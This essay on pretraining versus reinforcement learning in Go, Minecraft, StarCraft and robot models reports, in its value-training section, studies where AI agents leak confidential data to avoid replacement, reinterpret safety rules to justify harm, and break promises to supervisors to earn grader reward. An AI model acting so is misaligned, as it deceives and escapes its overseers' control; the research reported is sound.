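RECAP's robots and most of the driving systems learned by imitation before they practised. Some other systems have become extremely capable without imitating first. Pretraining may therefore be necessary only where random trial and error would take too long to find anything worth rewarding. The clearest comparison is in the board game Go, where DeepMind built one champion program that started from human games and another that did not.

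### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every possible sequence of moves.

AlphaGo's training resembled a language model's. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict expert players' moves in 30 million positions. On new positions, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from the games it won more likely and moves from the games it lost less likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.

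During a match, AlphaGo also used tree search to explore the most promising continuations before choosing a move. A second network, trained on self-play games, estimated who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The search worked better with suggestions from the imitation network than from the stronger reinforcement-trained one. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

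AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, plus a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that go through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. After the game, training reduces

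error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum covers every possible move a.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that the move leads to strong positions and spends 1,100 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move becomes 1,100/1,600, or about 0.69. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates its own search instead of people.

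After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Part of this improvement came from a better network design. In a separate test, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because Master used the same algorithm and type of network. Master also used human games and hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

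### Why self-play was enough for Go

A program can apply the rules of Go exactly, so the search is based on the true consequences of every move and the final score is always right. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength. Even when two copies of a program play at random, one of them wins, so about half of all attempts succeed from the start.

The amount of information in a win-or-lose result depends on the success rate p:

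information = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Each result provides an average of one bit of information at a success rate of 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. A beginner who played only against champions would almost never win, so each result would provide almost no information. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the success rate stays near 50% and the games gradually get harder.

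Robots can learn to walk without broad pretraining because even a clumsy attempt gets useful graded feedback, with no opponent needed. In simulation, the reward at each moment typically depends on how closely the robot matches a target speed, with penalties for falling or wasting energy. A policy with random weights falls almost immediately, but some attempts last slightly longer or move slightly further forward, and training can build on those. Developers can start with flat ground and add slopes and stairs as the robot improves. This training can be quick. Figure's humanoid walked on real ground after a few hours of training in simulation.

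### Minecraft without a head start

Graded rewards do not help if the system cannot earn even the first one. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, using Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

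The agent earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, beginning with a log. It used a mouse and keyboard as a person would, and cutting a log took about 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks half the time has a (½)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in 10¹⁸, even when it is already facing a tree. The whole training run contained only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames of play.

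The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but it doesn't record which keys the players pressed, much as ordinary video lacks a robot's motor commands. Researchers therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their actions. They trained a model on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. They used the model to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then pretrained a policy on that video to imitate the players. Later tests indicated that as few as 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, might have been enough to train the labelling model.

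Baker and colleagues then compared reinforcement learning from three starting points, with about 1.3 million ten-minute games in a run.

| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Occasionally got sticks from leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Pretrained on web video | Learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on videos of early play | Made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

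People given the same task made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The second row illustrates the coverage condition. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained model failed at smelting because it was too unlikely to try it, even when it had the materials. The third run also depended on a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Without it, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 games, having got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. While the model was learning to cut wood, it probably forgot skills that would have earned rewards later. The penalty preserved abilities the agent had not yet had a chance to use, whereas in image generators it mainly protected quality.

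The result depends partly on the game controls. Other researchers' agents had already found diamonds in about 0.1% of games, but with simplified actions that made exploration easier. If one command cut a whole log, an agent acting at random would earn the first reward far more often.

These cases suggest that the first stage matters most when random behaviour rarely earns a reward and neither self-play nor a series of increasingly difficult tasks leads from random behaviour to skill. The steps in such a series have to be small, and in Minecraft the first one was far too big.

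### StarCraft as a test of the rule

StarCraft II, a computer war game in which players build bases and armies in real time, could be an exception to this rule. The game has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited opportunities for self-play, so human examples should be unnecessary.

DeepMind's AlphaStar still needed human examples. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. It then practised for 44 days against past versions of itself and opponents trained to find its weaknesses, and finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

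In a smaller experiment, the team measured how much human data contributed, using one map, one of the game's three races and 10 billion training steps.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

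Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Human data also helped beyond giving the agent a good start. The penalty and the strategy rewards kept human play influential throughout practice and added another 520 points, enough for the last version to beat the one rated 1,020 about 95% of the time.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why self-play had so much trouble. At each step, an agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops would need thousands of well-chosen steps to switch to aircraft, and its first clumsy attempts would make it lose more often, so training discourages them. Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent can keep defeating its latest opponent without getting better overall.

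Self-play therefore provides plenty of feedback in StarCraft, but an agent that learns from it may stop improving before it plays well. To work from scratch, self-play needs a series of small improvements, each of which wins more games, that leads from random play to good play. Go seems to have such a series. StarCraft may have one too, but if so, 10 billion steps were too few to find it.

OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a similarly complicated team game, learned through self-play, without recordings of human games, and beat a professional team. Human knowledge came from the design of the task instead. As Vinyals and colleagues point out, the developers designed the rewards by hand, simplified some of the rules and restricted the choice of characters.

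### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Some researchers think the successes without human data show the direction AI should take. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot, by itself, make it better than people at many of the important ones. They say that developers are using up the best human data, and that this data does not contain discoveries people have yet to make. They also argue that a system that learns from human ratings cannot find strategies whose value its raters don't recognize.

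In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn for months or years from the consequences of their actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulated problems with precise rewards but did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. They expect the abundance of real-world measurements to make this possible.

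Such measurements would be harder to fool than a reward model, but many arrive slowly, and even an objective reward can be too infrequent to learn from. A student may take a few exams a year, while AlphaGo Zero finished more than a million games a day.

Sutton went further in July 2026, when he co-founded Oak Lab to build an agent that never stops learning and called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That week, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that training on fixed sets of human data had reached its ceiling, Jin (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In an interview Jin published two days later, Sutton said he was disappointed that the field had turned to human data after AlphaGo and its successors had shown the power of learning from simulated experience.

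In the same interview, Sutton proposed a remedy for rare rewards. An agent that could measure its own learning could earn a reward for making progress, long before it reached any outside goal. A baby similarly plays with a toy until it stops learning anything new, then moves on. The proposal directly addresses the problem in Minecraft, but Sutton offered it as a design idea, without results.

Sutton does not think better simulators are the answer. In an August podcast interview quoted by The Next Web (2026), he called the world "infinitely complex" and any simulation of it "microscopic". If he is right, AlphaGo Zero is a poor guide to learning in the physical world, because a program can simulate Go exactly.

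Results in Go support only a weak version of the claim that human data imposes a ceiling. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both learned from human games and still beat the best human players, so starting from human data does not limit a system to human ability if reinforcement learning follows. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This suggests that human data can still hold a system back in the long run, although Master's hand-designed inputs may also have contributed to its loss.

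Patel, who interviewed Sutton, similarly notes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that language models have won gold medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, but that nobody could have trained them to do so from scratch. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, since the model gets feedback on every token, whereas a score for a finished answer may have to cover tens of thousands of tokens. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but made later sources of energy possible. He thinks a method that uses no human data will probably win in the end.

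Silver and Sutton's own examples support this reply. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek, whose reasoning experiment started from a pretrained language model. In robotics, Harvey's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (2026) links GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration to Sutton's ideas, but the model had first gone through eight months of broad pretraining.

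Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide a better test. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce that their investment firm is backing the company, which aims to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. As investors, they have an obvious interest in its success.

A system trained without pretraining would lack some of what pretraining provides, even if it learned to explore very well. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so a program could work them out for itself, and human games were only a shortcut. But a system practicing alone could not learn what an English word means, what a contract requires or how a particular family likes its shirts folded, because people decide these things. Developers who skip imitation also give up much of the evidence about what people value.

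Silver and Sutton reply that people can be part of an agent's experience, as they are part of a dog's experience. An agent could learn words and customs from them, but only as fast as people were willing to respond to it.

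## Starting from a language model

If a robot's developers start from a language model, the robot does not have to learn what words mean from the people around it. The developers can continue training the model on robot data, or connect the finished model to a robot and let the model choose the movements.

### From plans to movements

SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used a language model only for planning. As Williams explains, the model could break a complicated job into short steps. Cleaning up a spill, for example, starts with getting a rag and going to the spill. The model had also learned enough about the world to choose sensibly between objects, such as a rag and a placemat. But it could not move the robot. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into a path for the arm, which was the harder part for many tasks.

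The next year, Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, used one network to interpret instructions and control the robot's movements. Its training included 130,000 robot demonstrations, which are expensive to record. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) notes that collecting about that many for RT-2's predecessor, RT-1, took 13 robots and 17 months.

A model like RT-2 can treat movements as tokens. Suppose a program divides the range from 12.8 centimetres backwards to 12.8 centimetres forwards into 256 one-millimetre steps, numbered from 0. Moving forward 5 centimetres is then step 178. Training can work exactly as it does for text, with "178" as the correct next token. A full command needs several such numbers, for the gripper's position and rotation.

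The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion weights, was the most capable. But it ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Even at three a second, a gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel 10 centimetres between commands.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a faster design. The main model, which handles images and text, first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". A separate action module with 300 million weights then uses flow matching, as the later π0.7 does, to produce the next second of movement commands. One system thus handles both planning and movement, which SayCan kept separate.

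The company trained π0.5 on web data and robot data. The web data consisted of captions, questions about pictures and object-locating tasks. The robot data came from many types of robot, but only about 400 hours came from mobile robots like the ones in the tests. In homes that were not in the training data, π0.5 could put away dishes, make a bed and wipe up a spill, although it often made mistakes. With about 100 environments in its training data, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

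### How much the language model contributes

Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5 without some of its data to find out what each source contributed. The figures below are the share of steps the robot completed, such as putting one object in its place, so they are higher than the share of whole jobs it finished.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Moving unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
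| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No data from the company's earlier collection on other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to the cleaning tasks, but it helped a lot when the instruction named a kind of object that wasn't in the robot data, mainly by helping the robot identify the right object. Recordings from other robots mattered more in both tests, so even here knowledge from the web supplemented physical data.

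This experiment measures the effect of web data during robot training, but not the effect of the starting weights, because every version of π0.5 started from a model already trained on images and text.

Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Foundry*, built two robot models with the same action module design but different starting weights. One started from a language model that they trained on 1 trillion tokens of text and then taught to handle images. The other started from Qwen3-VL, an existing model for images and text. In simulated tasks with two robot arms at a table, the first performed about as well as their laboratory's earlier system, and the second did much better. A stronger starting model therefore seems to make a better robot policy, though Qwen3-VL was also larger. Both starting models had learned from a great deal of text, so the result does not show how a robot policy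 would perform without text training.

A cleaner test would be to train the same network twice on the same robot data, once starting from a language model's weights and once from random weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got better results with pretraining, but they tested only the part of their system that scored a robot's attempts.

Some evidence suggests that robot models don't need to start from a pretrained model. He and Xu cite studies in which carefully tuned policies trained only on the target task matched policies that used pretrained visual features. Generalist's GEN models are also capable, though they were trained from scratch on physical data instead of starting from a language model.

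He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the thing that was supposed to transfer, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the claims. It is reasonable to believe that starting from a language model's weights helps robots handle unfamiliar objects and instructions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

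### When training on actions erodes knowledge

Training a language model on robot recordings can damage the knowledge that made it a good starting point. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the mismatch between the model's pretraining and its new task. The model was not pretrained to produce rapid motor signals, and learning to do so can overwrite features that would have helped it in new situations.

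The recordings also do little to preserve what the model already knows. If no robot in the data ever picks up a corkscrew, a model can forget what a corkscrew looks like without making any more errors in training. Nobody would notice until they asked for the corkscrew. Similar forgetting might affect a model's values, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests.

One remedy is to stop the action module from changing the main model. In a design like π0.5's, training reduces a total of two errors:

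total error = action error + λ × token error

The action error measures how far the module's movements are from the recorded ones. The token error measures how well the main model predicts text or movements written as tokens, and λ sets how much this error counts. The training program works backwards from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Ordinarily, both errors would affect the main model's weights, because the module bases its movements on the main model's features.

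Blocking the gradients, as researchers call the remedy, cuts this path at the boundary between the two networks. The updates then become

change in main model's weights ∝ −λ × (slope of token error)

change in action module's weights ∝ −(slope of action error)

where each slope gives the effect of a small change in those weights. The module can still use the main model's features, but it has to work with them as they are. The main model continues to learn about movement through the token error, in a form closer to its original training.

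Zha and colleagues use this block, although their method does not require it. They say it helps preserve the model's knowledge and makes training more stable. Their main comparison does not measure how much the block contributes, because the comparison varies only how movements are represented as tokens.

#### Movements in words

That change is the main idea of Language-Action Pre-training, or LAP. In a language model's training text, the phrase "move forward 5cm" is connected with forward motion, but the token "178" is not. If robot training uses such phrases, the model can use what it already learned about directions and distances, and its existing features need to change less.

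A simple program writes the phrases. It adds up the movements in a short stretch of a recording, rounds the total to whole centimetres or degrees, and fills in a template. If the gripper moves forward by 1, 2 and 2 centimetres while moving down by 1, 0 and 2, the program writes "move forward 5cm, move down 3cm". Half of the phrases describe the movement relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper. The text given to the model specifies which.

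The phrases leave out the exact path, so the action module trains on the original numbers. When the robot is working, only the module produces movements, and it can do so 25 times a second on one graphics card. Earlier systems that wrote out movements as text while the robot worked did so about 0.2 to 4 times a second.

Zha and colleagues tested their model, which has about 3 billion weights, on types of single-armed robot that were not in its training data, without training it further for them. The model succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the best earlier models. It could also adapt to new robots and harder tasks with as little as 40% of the data that earlier methods needed.

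Their design matches π0.5's except for the movement tokens, so the comparison is good evidence that the wording matters. It is weaker evidence about the language weights, because phrases in whole centimetres are also simpler and more uniform across robots than number codes, which might help even a model that had never learned a language.

### A general model at the controls

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, can control a robot without an action module. OpenAI promoted it for computer tasks such as game development and electrical engineering, but roboticists soon found that it could also look at camera images and specify where a gripper should move next, whereas SayCan's language model could only name the next step. According to Williams, people have used Astra to slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot.

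Conventional software still turns the gripper's position into angles for the arm's joints. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra does worse when it has to choose the joint angles itself, which is consistent with LAP's results. People ordinarily describe a movement with phrases like "five centimetres to the left", not with the six joint angles that would put a gripper there.

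Astra does much worse on tasks that require more precision. In one test described by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) cites studies in which Astra understood tasks and corrected small errors but had trouble with precise handling, fast movement and coordinating two arms.

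Other general models show the same pattern. RoboColiseum is a simulated test that gives every model the same instructions and controls. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra 75.99%, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan. The general models were better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and judging space, but all four were worse than a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but tried to lift it awkwardly. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

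The models are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests them on a real two-armed robot, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

#### RoboDojo

Williams reports that Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models including π0.5. The result was remarkable because Astra's developer had promoted it for office work and programming. But a model can lead RoboDojo even if the robot it controls is unreliable.

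*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in July 2026, before Astra's release. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 more on real hardware, all for two-armed robots. The simulated tasks test whether a policy can cope with changed surroundings, remember what it saw, work precisely, complete long sequences and follow instructions for goals that were not in its training data. The benchmark reports both a success rate and a score that credits partial progress.

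| Policy in simulation, July 2026 | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best of 30 | 8.80% | 13.07 |
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 11.41 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0.38% | 1.02 |
| Expert human operators | 76.03% | 80.42 |

The operators controlled the same simulated robots under the same time limits, so the tasks were feasible. On real robots, π0.5 succeeded 12.8% of the time, while the operators succeeded 100% of the time.

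The results for unfamiliar goals are especially strong evidence against the idea that language model weights make robots flexible. These tasks required skills that were in the training data but set goals that were not, and understanding the instruction should have helped. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 1.67% of the time, compared with 79.75% for people. In other tasks, changing the background, lighting, clutter and objects lowered π0.5's score from 20.92 to 5.82. Each policy had trained on only 100 demonstrations per task, which may partly explain these results.

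By December, Manifold AI's WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview had the highest success rate in simulation, at 36.05%, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026) that relies heavily on the company's claims. This is about four times July's best result but less than half the human rate. The model is specialised and generates video and movements together.

On other measures, general models are now ahead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, above every dedicated robot model. But the best general model finished only about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115, including the failed attempts. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, calculates that these figures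 could fall to about 3 minutes and $12 within a year if recent progress continues.

#### The cost of thinking between movements

Astra stops for seconds at a time to choose its next movement. Those pauses are fine for handling a block on a table, but too long for dealing with a falling cup or controlling a walking robot. When Astra took direct control of a four-legged robot that needed 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds, according to Jiqizhixin.

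*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, gives a more extreme example. A 30-second simulated run of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator had to pause the physics during each call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over before the first answer arrived.

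Combining Astra with a specialised model reduces the problem. In Galbot's tests, Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into a good starting position, and π0.5 then carried out the movement. Together they succeeded 48% of the time on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. They used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 22.6 million when Astra controlled the robot directly. SayCan divided the work in much the same way, but its planner and movement policy were far weaker.

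Researchers disagree about whether the division will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that models like Astra will take over completely, because they are slow and react poorly to sudden changes. They are also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model of its own in case it lost its internet connection.

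### Whether Astra learned from robot data

Vedder credits Astra's ability to control robots to the first-person video and teleoperation recordings in its pretraining. If this is right, Astra is weaker evidence than it seems that skill learned from text carries over to the physical world.

If Vedder is right, Astra's developers trained it on physical data as well as text, and other developers would need physical data to get the same result. Astra's knowledge of language could still have helped it use that data. If Vedder is wrong, progress in general models may give robots new abilities without anyone collecting more recordings.

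The other evidence is indirect. Jiqizhixin says that Astra controlled a cheap robot arm without special robot training. That may mean only that nobody had trained Astra for that arm, in which case its pretraining could still have included robot data.

Playground believes that the leading laboratories now fine-tune their models for robots. A general model usually controls a robot by writing code, so its skill with robots should depend on its skill at programming. Across 21 language models, the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its programming scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. On Playground's scale, a 382-point lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine.

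General intelligence did not explain the difference either. Robot data is a plausible cause, but better training in visual reasoning could have a similar effect. Playground acknowledges that its results cannot establish the cause. The models with the unusual ratings were released in November, so those ratings are weak evidence of how OpenAI trained the original Astra in September.

Language models seem to gain some ability to control robots without training on robot data. Anthropic reports that a general chat model "with no robotics training" can, on a good run, pick up a plate and set it on a stove. It can also write its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. In the same tests, current general models could not control a humanoid robot unless a pretrained policy handled the movement.

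## Training values into robots, image generators and biological models

A language model that controls a robot keeps what it learned from text about objects and instructions. It may also have learned what people approve and disapprove of, in which case developers would not have to write out everything the robot must not do. This is the hope behind the values premise, the idea that post-training only has to point to values a pretrained model already represents.

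A protein model can't be honest or dishonest in the way a chatbot can. A chatbot is dishonest when it asserts something that it internally represents as false. A protein model assigns probabilities to amino acid sequences, which can be wrong but don't assert anything. The nearest equivalent to honesty is calibration, which means that about 90% of the designs the model rates as 90% likely to fold do fold. Laboratory experiments can test this without any judgment about values.

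Refusal is just as awkward for a protein model, which receives part of a sequence and continues it. Its developers could add a symbol that means "no" and train the model to produce it for certain protein families. The model would then recognise those families, but its training would not teach it why they were chosen. It also could not tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning harm, because the purpose of a request does not appear in the sequence.

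The example shows three separate requirements for training values into a model. The model has to represent what is at stake, such as who might get hurt. People need a way to state a value or judge the model's outputs against it. And the training has to generalise to cases that nobody wrote down. Protein models represent the stakes poorly and give people almost no way to express or apply a value. Language models meet the first two requirements, but their developers still have trouble with generalisation.

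### How well value training works for language models

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model values, but a set of examples usually fits more than one interpretation of what the model should learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the preferences. Afterward, the copy given the affordability explanation preferred cheaper art, clothing and transport, while the copy given the American culture explanation endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

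The extra stage comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses documents that discuss the developer's model spec, a written description of how the model should behave. Li and colleagues also tried it on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were simple one-question chats that looked nothing like the test. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%.

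Explaining the rules helped too. When the spec contained five bare rules, one of the models reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%.

This is good evidence that the values premise holds for text. A developer can give a reason in ordinary words because pretraining has already taught the model what the words mean, and the reason then applies to cases that the rules don't mention. But the advantage may shrink with heavier training. In one of the two models, training on many examples with written reasoning eventually worked about as well without the documents as with them.

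An earlier experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), was less encouraging. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems choosing good actions, and another on documents about AI systems choosing bad ones. Both copies then went through ordinary post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. They still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic tests of the copies as agents, the average difference was not significant, and the copy trained on bad conduct sometimes behaved better.

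These documents were stories about AI conduct, not explanations of a spec, and no fine-tuning on good conduct followed. The result therefore does not contradict Li and colleagues, but it suggests that training on documents alone has little lasting effect on how a model acts.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to pursue the wrong goal. A model that does whatever earns a high score behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the scoring is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the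 two preferences were swapped.

The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and measured how often it used the tool anyway to finish the job. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
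|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed would earn a reward, much as older arguments about reward-driven agents predicted. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also followed the grader more on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. How they handled conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues studied only one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. A released model would also go through safety training, but they suspect that such a model might learn from it when honesty is rewarded, rather than learn to be honest.

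### Physical safety in robots

A robot can hurt someone while doing a sensible task if it swings its arm into a bystander. It can also cause harm by correctly following a bad instruction, such as one to put a phone on a hot cooktop. Physical safety covers avoiding collisions and excessive force, but declining the instruction requires judgement about what to do.

A robot trained to copy successful demonstrations may not even be physically safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks robot policies in simulation for faults such as pressing too hard or knocking into nearby objects. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

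Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy to avoid such faults. Their simulated homes contain five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have passed out of view, fragile objects close together, objects about to fall, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation costs one point. The goal is the highest average reward for completing tasks, on condition that

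average cost ≤ b

The team set the limit b at 20% of the cost that FLaRe ran up. FLaRe is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning only to improve task success. Training minimises

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost − b)

and adjusts λ, the price of a violation, along the way. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can concentrate on the task. With a fixed price, somebody has to guess the right value in advance. None of the fixed prices that kept the cost within the limit gave as high a success rate.

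| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost of violations, FLaRe | Cost of violations, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Picking up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Finding and fetching an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and the policy also succeeded slightly more often. It stayed much safer than FLaRe when the team changed the colours, lighting and materials. It was also careful when it failed: in tasks designed to be nearly impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. However, it needed to practise with the hazards. A version trained in simple one-room scenes without them had a cost of 5.01 when finding objects. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a real robot, but only for a picking task.

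The two-stage recipe works well here because a simulator can detect a collision as reliably as a program can check a sum. But engineers had to define all five hazards in code, and the policy learned nothing about why they matter. It would presumably not avoid a danger they left out, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) has a vision-language model score the robot's safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label violations by hand. It also trains the policy to recover when it approaches an unsafe state, instead of trading safety against reward throughout. The paper reports 57% lower violation costs on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's.

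*VLSA* (2025) argues against relying on training at all, because penalizing violations during training only makes them less likely. It adds a separate layer that enforces limits while the robot is running. This seems better for any limit that engineers can state exactly, such as a minimum distance from a person.

### Judgement about what a robot should do

Nobody can list every instruction that a household robot should decline. Google DeepMind has tried to cover them with robot constitutions, which are rules written into the prompt of a language model that judges what the robot may do. This approach uses the model's existing values and involves no further training.

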